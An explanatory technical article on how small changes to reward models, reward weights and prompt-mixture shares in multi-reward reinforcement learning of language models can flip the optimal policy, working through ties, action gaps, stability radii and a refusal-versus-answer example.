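# How small changes in reward models and training data shift language models trained with several rewards

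## How several reward models and a data mixture train one language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict a huge body of text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to prompts, other programs score the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of the leading models rarely use a single score. One program checks mathematics, another runs code against tests, and another estimates whether a reply is safe. The prompts come from a mixture of domains, in proportions the developers choose.

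A small change to one of these reward models, to its weight, or to the mixture of prompts can produce a noticeably different model. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) reports a case in which a laboratory slightly modified the safety reward model, one of three, and the retrained model behaved differently on tests of safety and human values. The questions are why small changes can have this effect and how often they do.

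### The training loop

In this setting, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output based on the text so far. For a prompt x and an answer y, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy π writes y in reply to x.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives figures for each step of the loop. A training step takes 32 questions. The policy writes 16 answers to each, which differ because the system samples each token from the policy's probabilities. Reward models score the 512 answers. The algorithm then shifts the parameters so that answers that scored better than the others on the same question become more likely and the rest less likely, and the next step starts from the slightly altered policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version, went through 10,400 such steps. It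 learned from the scores alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, so a quirk in a score could affect the model at thousands of steps.

In the broad sense, a reward model is any model or program that scores outputs; a specialised one covers a single domain or quality. Some reward models are rule-based programs. DeepSeek's compares the final answer with a reference answer for mathematics and runs tests for code. Others are neural networks that learn from examples. To build a reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had another language model judge pairs of answers and kept 66,000 pairs, dropping those without a clear winner. Its safety reward model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A learned score is an estimate that would change slightly with a different sample of pairs or a different cut-off for a clear winner. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*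 (2026) distinguishes the ground-truth reward, which expresses what the developers want, from the proxy reward, which the algorithm maximises. The small changes discussed here are changes to the proxy reward.

Many developers add a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from. With π₀ for that starting model, the goal becomes to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

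with the sum running over all possible answers y. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Suppose the starting model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10. The divergence is then about 0.37. At the coefficient β = 0.04 of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, the charge is about 0.015. At the β = 0.001 of *DeepSeek-R1* it is under 0.0004, which is very little next to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift and set no fixed limit on its total.

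Developers differ on whether to keep the KL term. The Allen Institute for AI left it out when training its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), to allow freer updates, and reports no loss of stability. The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, tried keeping it to control drift.

### Shares of prompts and sums of rewards

With several domains, the objective is a weighted sum. Xu writes it for N domains, and in a slightly simplified notation it reads

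J(π) = p₁ · E[R₁(x, y)] + … + p_N · E[R_N(x, y)].

In the k-th term, the prompt x comes from domain k, the answer y comes from the policy, Rₖ is the reward model for that domain, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The number pₖ is the domain's share of the training prompts, and the shares add up to 1. *Harmony in Diversity* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with different letters.

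*Olmo 3* shows what the symbols stand for in a real model. Its reasoning version trained on a pool of 104,869 prompts:

| Domain | Prompts | Share | What produces the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 28.8% | Functions that check each constraint; 1 if the answer meets all of them, else 0 |
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 28.8% | Comparison with a reference answer; 1 or 0 |
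| Code | 23,110 | 22.0% | Test cases |
| General chat | 21,387 | 20.4% | A language model acting as judge; any value from 0 to 1 |

For code, the institute tried two rewards, the fraction of tests passed and an all-or-nothing version. These are fairly different functions, since a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 under the first and 0 under the second. The institute also relied partly on judgement to set each dataset's share of the mixture. Full runs cost too much to compare every mixture, so it looked at results from each dataset alone and aimed for roughly equal shares across domains, with slightly more mathematics and instruction following. It then reused the 7-billion-parameter model's mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model.

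In the formula, pₖ and Rₖ appear only as a product, so changing the data mixture is equivalent, in theory, to changing the rewards. For example, doubling the reward for mathematics has the same effect on the objective as doubling the weight of the mathematics prompts, up to an overall rescaling.

The policy also receives no domain label. Xu points out that a single policy has to serve all the reward models, with only the text of the prompt to indicate which of them will score its response.

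A different arrangement applies several rewards to the same answer and adds them up:

r(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + … + wₙ · rₙ(x, y).

The w's are aggregation weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual approach when developers want, for example, a correct answer that is also short. Rewards with equal weights can still have unequal influence if their ranges differ. In one of the paper's experiments, where the model learns to call external tools, the format reward is 0 or 1 while the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, six times the range.

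The two arrangements produce different kinds of conflict. In the multi-domain sum, each answer gets one score, and training on mathematics can make the model less safe only because both domains train the same parameters. In the weighted sum, the same answer can score well on one reward and badly on another, and the weights determine which reward matters more.

*DeepSeek-R1* both adds rewards together and selects reward models by dataset. For mathematics questions, it adds an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. General prompts belong to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the main score comes from that dataset's reward model alone. For a request that is both useful and somewhat risky, the main score therefore depends on which dataset contains the request. In all these cases, the "effective reward" is the single combined reward on which the policy trains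 for a given prompt.

Some developers first train a separate specialist for each domain instead of training one model on the mixture. They then merge the specialists, either by combining their parameters or by distillation, in which one student model learns to match the specialists' probabilities. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used mixed training, while GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash used separate training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage followed by two rounds of distillation from domain teachers. The distillation objective still has one weight per domain, so separate training only postpones the choice of weights.

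Training one model on several domains does not always cause much interference between them. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on five domains at once showed little interference and did about as well as merged specialists, using 58.3% of the computing time. But Yu and colleagues examined the interactions between individual prompts and found sizeable helpful and harmful effects that nearly cancelled in the total. Low net interference on one mixture is therefore weak evidence that interference will stay low when the proportions change.

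### From scores to an update

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If a group of answers has rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Take four answers to one mathematics question, with an accuracy reward and a format reward of equal weight:

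| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Sum | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: correct, right format | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B: correct, wrong format | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: wrong, right format | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: wrong, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is 1. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.71 and answer A's normalized score is 1/0.71 = 1.41. Training then raises the probability of every token in A, lowers that of every token in D, and gives no push up or down to B or C.

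This calculation divides the sum of squares by four, as Yu and colleagues do. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives advantages of ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards. Group size matters because each answer is measured only against the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this is why GRPO often runs with far more answers per prompt than other methods. The number was 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and 8 in Xu's experiments. With eight answers, each one's advantage depends a good deal on which seven others were randomly drawn, which is one reason two runs of an identical recipe diverge.

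Clipping also limits each update. With Xu's setting of 0.2, once the probability of a token in a good answer has risen 20% above its old value, raising it further on that batch does not increase the objective.

The formula depends only on the relative scores within a group. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing through its scores. *Olmo 3* discards such groups and refills the batch with others, so the domain shares in the updates can differ from those in the prompt pool. Doubling every reward in a group also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation doubles too. GRPO differs in this respect from the objective above, in which doubling a reward did have an effect. The Allen Institute dropped the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the advantages on questions that the model nearly always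 gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

### What counts as a small change

Xu measures a change in reward by its maximum, the largest |R(x, y) − R′(x, y)| over all prompts and answers, where R is the old reward and R′ the new one. With several reward models, the measure is the largest such value among them. (For the safety reward model in the case above, Xu calls the modification slight and attaches no number to it.)

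Suppose the weight on format in the table of four answers rises from 1 to 1.1. No score changes by more than 0.1, but B and C are no longer tied. C, the wrong answer in the right format, now has an advantage of +0.07, and B, the correct answer, has −0.07. These advantages push the model weakly, but in the same direction every time such a group comes up. Adding 5 points to every score is a far larger change by Xu's measure, yet it leaves all the advantages unchanged.

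*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two rewards far apart in Euclidean distance can still order all policies identically, while two that are close can order them in opposite ways. *STARC* (2023) proposes better distances. When two rewards are close by such a measure, a policy optimised for one can lose only a small part of the reward available under the other. An earlier distance called EPIC does not guarantee this. But STARC's guarantee limits only the loss of reward. B and C earn the same total, so a policy could move from always writing B to always writing C without losing any reward.

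An alternative is to count how many pairs of answers change places in the ranking. This count ignores harmless changes of scale, but it also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the initial policy tends to write, training by policy gradient (the family of methods that includes GRPO) is slow, no matter how accurate the ranking. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce different policies after the same number of steps. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are instead oversensitive, giving different scores to answers of equal quality even when they are good at telling good answers from bad. Retraining such a model could reorder many answers of equal quality while barely changing its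 accuracy on a standard test.

The cleanest measure of the difference between two policies is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute difference between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no output in common. For the 50–50 and 90–10 policies above, it is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The distance can be much larger for whole answers than for single tokens. If it is 0.01 at each token, it can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, for answers of 100 tokens.

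Most published comparisons use none of these and report benchmark scores, which can change a lot or not at all for the same amount of underlying change in the model. The best figures come from work on compressed models, which are copies that take fewer resources to run, made by deleting or rounding a model's parameters. Comparing two models poses the same problem there as in reinforcement learning. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), two compression methods applied to the same small model produced equal KL divergence from the original and changed its token choices at nearly the same rate. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

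A model's answers can also change while its score stays the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and in 145 of them the two had the same accuracy. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the items had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

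## Why the best policy can jump when the reward barely moves

Suppose a reward model gives two different answers to a prompt the same top score. A policy that always writes the first answer is optimal, and so is a policy that always writes the second. If the second answer's score then rises by 0.001, only the second policy is still optimal, so a model that always wrote the first answer would have to switch entirely to the second to be optimal again.

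Xu formalizes this observation in theorems about the reward-policy map, which takes a reward and returns the optimal policy for it. The theorems start with a single reward and extend to several rewards once these are combined into one effective reward.

### Values move smoothly

Xu treats writing as a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions taken in sequence. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and R(s, a) is the reward for writing that token there. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 tokens away counts for about 37% of its size. The optimal value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from writing a and then continuing as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation

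Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the text with a added and the maximum runs over the possible next tokens a′.

Now change the reward by at most ε at any state and token, and let D be the largest change in any optimal value. A value can change because the immediate reward changes, by at most ε, or because the best value at the next step changes, by at most D, which the discount reduces to γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

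D ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The bound is 10ε for γ = 0.9 and 100ε for γ = 0.99. Adding ε to every reward reaches it by raising every value by ε/(1 − γ), but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Xu describes the bound as a standard result. It is looser than necessary for reward models that score a finished answer once, because changing that score by at most ε changes every value by at most ε.

### The set of best tokens can shrink

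If three tokens in a state have values 1, 1 and 0.9, the first two are optimal. A reward change that moves every value by less than 0.05 cannot make the third token optimal, but an arbitrarily small change can make either of the first two suboptimal. Mathematicians call this property upper hemicontinuity, and Xu derives it from a theorem that Claude Berge published in a 1963 book.

Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward if each state has exactly one best token, both for the original reward and for all rewards close to it. Xu takes this to mean that small adjustments cause only minor changes in the text. With a finite vocabulary, the optimal policy does not change at all for rewards close enough to the original, because the best token cannot move part of the way towards another token.

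The "every state" condition is hard to satisfy because the states include every string of tokens up to the maximum length, including gibberish, and a tie in at least one of them is almost certain. But this also weakens the opposite theorem, which requires a tie at only one state, even if the policy never reaches it. A jump at a state that no prompt leads to would not change any answers.

The proof of that opposite theorem works backwards. A change in one reward can affect the values at many states, which makes its consequences hard to follow, so Xu chooses the new values first. Take a state where a₁ and a₂ tie for best and the policy writes a₁. Raise the value of a₂ there by a small amount d, leave the other tied tokens alone, and rearrange the Bellman equation to find the reward that produces these values:

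R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ · max Q′(s′, a′).

This reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)d. However small d is, a₂ is now the only best token, and the policy has to switch.

For text, the new reward is easy to write down because only one state leads to any given text: the same text without its last token. If only the value of a₂ changes, the reward for writing a₂ rises by d, the reward for the token just before it falls by γd, and all other rewards stay the same. That decrease cancels the gain for all earlier decisions, so they don't change. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) had already used this step, recovering a reward from its value function, in a proof about how well a policy computed for one reward does on another.

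Splitting the probability evenly among the tied tokens does not prevent the jump. Suppose ten tokens tie and each has probability 0.1. After the change in reward, one of them has probability 1, and the total variation distance is ½(0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.9. For m tied tokens the distance is (m − 1)/m, whatever d is. No other split gives a smaller distance in the worst case, because at least one tied token must have probability 1/m or less, and the change could favour that token.

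Developers can also break ties on purpose. In a tie-breaker result, Xu shows that for any ε above zero, some reward within ε of the original makes a chosen action strictly better than one it was tied with. If a correct answer in free text ties with a correct answer in a structured format, a bonus of 0.01 for the format makes the structured answer score higher. A bonus between 0 and b can reverse the order of two answers only if their original scores differ by less than b, so a wrong answer can't overtake a right one that originally scored at least b higher.

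One of Xu's examples is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the answer misses a requested length. The trained models learned to follow the requested lengths. Missing by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, which is enough to change the ranking of correct answers. A wrong answer of the requested length beats a correct one only if the correct one misses by more than 3,333 tokens. The method is a good example of steering among answers that tie on correctness, but it is weak evidence that tiny changes in reward cause jumps in the best policy, because 0.3 is not tiny next to a reward of 1.

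### How much change the best choice survives

The action gap g is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A reward change of at most ε can lower the best action's value by ε/(1 − γ) and raise its rival's by the same amount. The best action therefore stays best whenever 2ε/(1 − γ) is smaller than g, or

ε < g(1 − γ) / 2.

This threshold is a stability radius. It follows in one line from Xu's bound on values, and it matters as much as the jump theorem because it shows where jumps cannot happen. In a close parallel, *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that where the gap is positive, the best action stays best under any sufficiently small change in values.

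With a gap of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the radius is 0.0005. If each whole answer counts as one action with one score, there is no later reward to discount, so the radius is g/2, or 0.05. This radius is exact, because lowering the best answer's score by 0.05 and raising the runner-up's by 0.05 produces a tie. For token-by-token rewards, the formula usually gives too small a radius, because a change would reach the limit only if it lowered every later reward on one path and raised every later reward on the other.

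### Exact ties and near-ties

Pass/fail rewards produce many exact ties. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives 1 to every solution that ends correctly, whether it is elegant, rambling or wrong in the middle. Xu points out that such a reward satisfies all the continuity assumptions and causes trouble only because it makes many actions equally good. These rewards are common. More than half the prompts in Olmo 3's pool came from domains where an answer scores 1 or 0.

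Ties are even more common among individual tokens. It is still possible to write the correct answer from almost any partial solution, so almost every next token has the same optimal value, including the first token of a pointless detour.

Xu's discount factor makes a short correct solution worth more than a long one, although Xu treats the two as tied under an accuracy-only reward. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 at its last token and γ = 0.99, finishing after 100 tokens is worth about 0.366 and finishing after 101 is worth about 0.362. The two solutions do tie when the score applies to the whole answer without discounting, as it does in GRPO.

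Learned reward models with real-valued scores rarely give exact ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* illustrates this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", for which six of the eight listed candidates are correct. By the true reward all six tie at 1, and a policy that spread its probability evenly over them could shift by 5/6 after a tiny change. ArmoRM, a published reward model, scores the candidates as follows:

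| Candidate | Correct? | ArmoRM score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 |

Djokovic is now the unique best answer, with a gap of 0.010 over Halep and a radius of 0.005. Retraining could easily move a score by more than that, and the optimal policy would then answer Halep every time.

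How often such near-ties occur depends on how the scores of equally good answers are spread. *Discretizing Reward Models* analyses a simple case in which these scores fall uniformly over a fixed range. Two such answers then have scores within 1% of the range of each other about 2% of the time. Among a hundred answers with independent scores, the top two are that close about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The more good answers a prompt allows, the smaller the gap between the top two is likely to be, so near-ties should be most common for open-ended requests, which may have thousands of good answers.

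*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the same thing for a whole task. It assumes that the share of states with an action gap below ε shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε. Halving the change in reward then cuts the upper limit on the share of states at risk to a half if the power is 1, or a quarter if it is 2. Xu gives no such distribution for language models. Without one, we can't tell from the theorems whether a given change in reward puts one prompt in ten at risk or one in a million.

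### A typical change is not the worst case

Xu proves that at a tie some tiny change causes a jump. This leaves open how often an ordinary change would.

When actions are exactly tied, small random changes to the reward can easily change which policy is best. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds an independent random number between 0 and ξ to every reward and proves that, with high probability, every state then has a single best action. If a policy always writes one of m tied answers, independent noise of this kind makes a different answer best with probability (m − 1)/m. The noise helps in that paper because a unique best policy makes it easier to prove how many samples a planning algorithm needs.

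The new winner may not be secure, however. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guaranteed gap is

ξδ(1 − γ) / (3 · S · A²),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, ξ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is less than two ten-billionths. Typical gaps may be far larger than this minimum, but the theorem does not rule out a second jump after another equally small change.

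Near-ties are less fragile than exact ties. If two answers' scores differ by g, and each score changes independently and uniformly by up to ε in either direction, the order reverses with probability (2ε − g)²/(8ε²) for g up to 2ε. That is 50% at an exact tie, 12.5% when the gap equals ε, and about 3% when it is 1.5ε. In the worst case, changes of this size can reverse any gap smaller than 2ε, but over much of that range random changes usually leave the winner in place.

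Real changes to reward models are also correlated across answers. Correcting a pass/fail checker on one type of problem leaves the ties on every other problem intact, while a retrained reward model may add 0.01 to every cautious answer. The cautious answer then scores higher wherever a bolder one was ahead by less than 0.01, so all the reversals favor caution. People would notice this as a change in the language model's character, whereas the same number of reversals in random directions might look like noise.

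### What a jump costs in reward

A policy that jumps need not gain much by it. Let π be optimal under the old reward R, and let R′ differ from R by at most ε. Keeping π under R′ loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

in value. The best achievable value can rise by no more than ε/(1 − γ), and π's own value can fall by no more than the same amount. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves this as a helper lemma. For whole answers with one score, a change of 0.01 makes the old policy at most 0.02 worse than the new optimum.

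A small change in reward can cause a large change in behaviour, but it cannot cause a large loss of the reward used in training. The large changes are mainly in behaviour that this reward does not measure, such as which of two correct names the model gives, how it phrases a refusal, or how it does on a safety test not used in training. Training curves could therefore look almost identical for two quite different policies, which limits what developers can learn from them.

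Xu also shows that a policy can be optimal for the training reward but fall short on the complete reward if, at some state it reaches, an equally optimal action would bring more of a quality the training reward omits. Xu connects this with experiments by Fu and colleagues, who trained several Qwen models to reason. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, while the share of its answers that met every instruction fell from 15.95% to 10.48%. These numbers fit the result but do not establish that ties between optimal actions were the cause, because training on correctness may have eroded the model's earlier ability to follow instructions.

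The guarantee of a small loss also depends on the reward change being small everywhere. Developers normally check a learned reward model on a sample of answers, but a small average error there allows large errors on answers that are rare in the sample, and optimisation can find those answers. Lukas, in *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, summarises a mathematical analysis of when a reward model's training data guarantee that its optimal policy will do well by the true reward. Many realistic data distributions give no such worst-case guarantee. A retrained reward model that agrees with its predecessor on nearly all test pairs may therefore not count as a small change in Xu's sense.

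### Optimal policies and trained policies

Everything above concerns optimal policies, and no developer trains a language model to the optimum. A training run takes a limited number of steps from a particular starting model, which smooths the jump. Take two answers that start at 50% each, and let plain policy gradient act on a small difference between their scores. In the idealised case of very small steps and no sampling noise, the time needed to reach a 90–10 split is inversely proportional to that difference. A difference of 0.001 takes ten times as long as one of 0.01. After any fixed number of steps, a sufficiently small change in reward has had only a small effect, and the full jump appears only in the limit of endless training. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small differences within a group, so this reassurance applies less well to it.)

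When several answers tie exactly on reward, the starting model and the luck of sampling determine which ones GRPO training strengthens. A group of answers that all succeed gives no training signal, so training does not favor any of them. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that in a group with both successes and failures, the successes have positive advantages. Under a pass/fail reward these advantages are all equal, so training strengthens whichever correct answers the policy happened to write.

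Training can also miss the new optimum. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies small language models in a puzzle environment where the best decision is known exactly. A model can learn a new action from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. When the right action is rare, each run learns it either fully or not at all. Suppose a bonus makes a particular answer the single best one, but the policy writes it once in 1,000 tries. With 16 answers per question, only about 1.6% of groups would contain it. A short run might never sample it, and the policy would then end up where it would have without the bonus.

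A policy can also change when the reward does not change at all. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

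Small action gaps were part of the explanation, since a learning method that widens the gaps reduced switching substantially. Most switches were between actions with different effects, so exact ties were not the cause. The 10% figure does not apply to language models, because these agents always take the action with the highest estimate, whereas a language model samples from probabilities that usually shift gradually. But the experiment shows that small gaps and noisy updates can reverse many choices even when the reward does not change.

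Xu acknowledges most of these limits, including the lack of systematic empirical tests. Xu leaves the joint effect of ties and training noise to future work, but suggests that together they could make runs of the same recipe diverge. The paper does include experiments with changed rewards and data, but if noise alone can decide a near-tie, a difference between two single runs cannot establish that the change in reward caused it. As of December 2026, the paper appears to have no published reply. Most of its mathematical ingredients are older than language models trained this way, and there is little reason to doubt the theorems, but the existence of jumps is weak evidence that they explain what developers see.

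## How weights, data shares and conflicting rewards create near-ties

When a reward model scores one answer well above another, a small change to the model cannot reverse their order. But if a second reward model scores the other answer higher by a similar margin, the two answers' combined scores may be almost equal. The single-reward theorems then apply to the combined score, and a small change can determine which answer scores higher.

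### The effective reward

Xu models the combination as a weighted average whose weights can vary with the text:

R_eff(s, a) = w₁(s) · R₁(s, a) + … + w_N(s) · R_N(s, a).

As before, s is the text so far and a is the next token. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for every text. Xu interprets wₖ(s) as the language model's estimate of how relevant domain k is to s, so for a geometry problem, nearly all the weight would be on the mathematics reward.

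Xu assumes that the weights stay fixed when the reward models change. This would be true of a separate routing network that developers train first and then freeze. Otherwise, a small change in one reward model could also shift the weights and so change the effective reward a lot.

If the weights are fixed and no reward model's scores change by more than ε, the effective reward, which is their weighted average, cannot change by more than ε either. If only reward model k changes, the limit is wₖε, where wₖ is its weight. For example, retraining a safety model with a weight of 0.3 might shift its scores by up to 0.02, which changes the effective reward by at most 0.006. Averaging also reduces random error. If two equally weighted rewards have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their average is typically about 30% smaller.

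Xu proves a general bound that is the same whether or not the reward models agree. Xu later writes that significant conflict between the reward models may make the effective reward highly sensitive to changes in any one of them, which is wrong under the paper's own assumption. Xu also correctly names unstable weights as a cause of sensitivity, but the fixed-weight analysis does not cover them.

Conflict between rewards shrinks the action gap. Let d₁ be the amount by which the first reward model scores answer A above answer B, and d₂ the same for the second. With equal weights, the combined gap is |d₁ + d₂|/2. If d₁ and d₂ have the same sign, this gap is at least as large as the smaller of |d₁| and |d₂|. If they have opposite signs, they can cancel and leave a near-tie even when both are large.

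Suppose the sizes of d₁ and d₂ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The combined gap is then below 0.01 on about 4% of the prompts where the reward models disagree about the better answer, but on only 0.02% of those where they agree. With a single reward model, the gap would be below 0.01 on 1% of prompts. Real scores won't follow this distribution, so the percentages are only illustrative.

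### A refusal that depends on the second decimal

Take an ambiguous request, such as how to open a car door without the key. The safety reward model gives a refusal 1 and a full answer 0. The helpfulness reward model gives the refusal 0.2 and the full answer 1. If w is the weight on safety, the effective rewards are

refusal: w · 1 + (1 − w) · 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8w

full answer: w · 0 + (1 − w) · 1 = 1 − w.

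They are equal when 1.8w = 0.8, so the critical weight is 4/9, or about 0.444.

| Safety weight | Refusal | Full answer | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.800 | Full answer |
| 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.600 | Full answer |
| 0.44 | 0.552 | 0.560 | Full answer |
| 0.45 | 0.560 | 0.550 | Refusal |
| 0.70 | 0.760 | 0.300 | Refusal |

As the weight on safety rises from 0.44 to 0.45, the optimal policy switches from always answering to always refusing. Neither reward model is close to a tie on its own. The ranking by safety alone stays the same if scores change by less than 0.5, and the ranking by helpfulness alone stays the same if they change by less than 0.4. At a weight of 0.44, the combined ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if scores change by less than 0.004.

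Moving weight Δ from helpfulness to safety changes each answer's effective reward by Δ · (R₁ − R₂), where R₁ is its safety score and R₂ its helpfulness score. The refusal gains 0.8Δ and the full answer loses Δ, so the difference between their effective rewards changes by 1.8Δ. If the two reward models gave identical scores, shifting weight between them would have no effect.

The critical weight on safety also depends on the reward models. It equals v/(u + v), where u is the refusal's lead over the full answer in safety reward and v is the full answer's lead in helpfulness reward. If v is 0.8 and retraining reduces u from 1 to 0.95, the critical weight rises from 0.444 to 0.457. With the safety weight left at 0.45, the best response then switches from refusing to answering.

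At the critical weight both responses earn 0.556, so a plot of the combined reward would barely show the switch. Separate plots of safety and helpfulness would show it clearly, because moving from answering to refusing raises the safety score from 0 to 1 and lowers the helpfulness score from 1 to 0.2. The limit on lost reward established in the single-reward case applies only to the combined reward, not to its components separately.

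A model's overall refusal rate may still change gradually, because different prompts have different critical weights. If these were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7, moving the safety weight from 0.44 to 0.45 would flip 2% of the ambiguous prompts. The overall rate would change suddenly only if many prompts had nearly the same critical weight. This could happen if the reward models gave the same scores across a whole category of prompts, such as 1 for every refusal and 0 for every answer on a given topic. Xu does not estimate how critical weights are distributed either.

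### Data shares as hidden weights

Developers who never choose such a weight still set one through their data. In the multi-domain objective, pₖ is domain k's share of the training prompts. Let fₖ(x) be the frequency of prompt x within that domain. Collecting all the terms for each prompt gives

J(π) = Σ E[p₁f₁(x) · R₁(x, y) + … + p_N f_N(x) · R_N(x, y)],

where the sum runs over prompts x and the average over the policy's answers y. The best answer to x maximises the expression in brackets. Dividing that expression by the total frequency of x does not change which answer is best, and it turns the coefficients into weights that add up to 1:

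wₖ(x) = pₖfₖ(x) / [p₁f₁(x) + … + p_N f_N(x)].

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that a prompt came from domain k, given its text. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1980 method by White and Kim that assumes one unknown objective is the true one and treats each objective's weight as the probability that it is the true one. A language model that receives no domain label faces much the same uncertainty.

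Xu notes that a policy optimal for the effective reward also maximises the training objective if every domain has the same prompts and wₖ = pₖ. The derivation above also covers domains with different prompts. The prompt stays in the text while the model generates the answer, so its weights are the same at every token. These weights depend only on the data, which supports Xu's assumption that they stay fixed when the reward models change.

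Suppose safety and helpfulness are the only two domains, and the car-door question is twice as frequent among safety prompts as among helpfulness prompts. If p is the safety domain's share of the data, the question's safety weight is 2p/(1 + p). Raising the share from 28% to 29% raises the weight from 0.438 to 0.450, which is enough to change the model's response from an answer to a refusal.

Real datasets seldom contain the same prompt in two domains. In principle, a policy could answer the wording from the helpfulness set and refuse a near-copy from the safety set. But neural networks tend to treat similar prompts alike, so the relevant frequency is probably that of the whole cluster of similar prompts. If the car-door question appeared in nine equally frequent versions, four in the safety set and five in the helpfulness set, their shared safety weight would be 4/9, exactly the critical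 value. Deleting one safety version would lower the weight to 3/8 and make answering best, while deleting one helpfulness version would raise it to 1/2 and make refusing best. Removing a few ambiguous prompts, as Xu did in one experiment, could therefore have a disproportionately large effect.

If a prompt belongs to only one domain, the formula gives that domain a weight of 1 for any share above zero. Halving the share of mathematics prompts therefore does not change the ideal answer to a calculus problem. It can still change a trained model's answer, because the model uses the same parameters for all domains and training stops long before the optimum.

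Yu and colleagues give a formula for the effect of shared parameters. After one small update, the training loss on prompt i changes by approximately

−η · (vᵢ‖gᵢ‖² + Σ vⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ),

where η is the step size, vⱼ is the weight of prompt j in the batch, and gⱼ is the gradient of its loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The sum runs over all the other prompts. When gᵢ·gⱼ is positive, training on prompt j also reduces the loss on prompt i, and when it is negative, training on j increases that loss.

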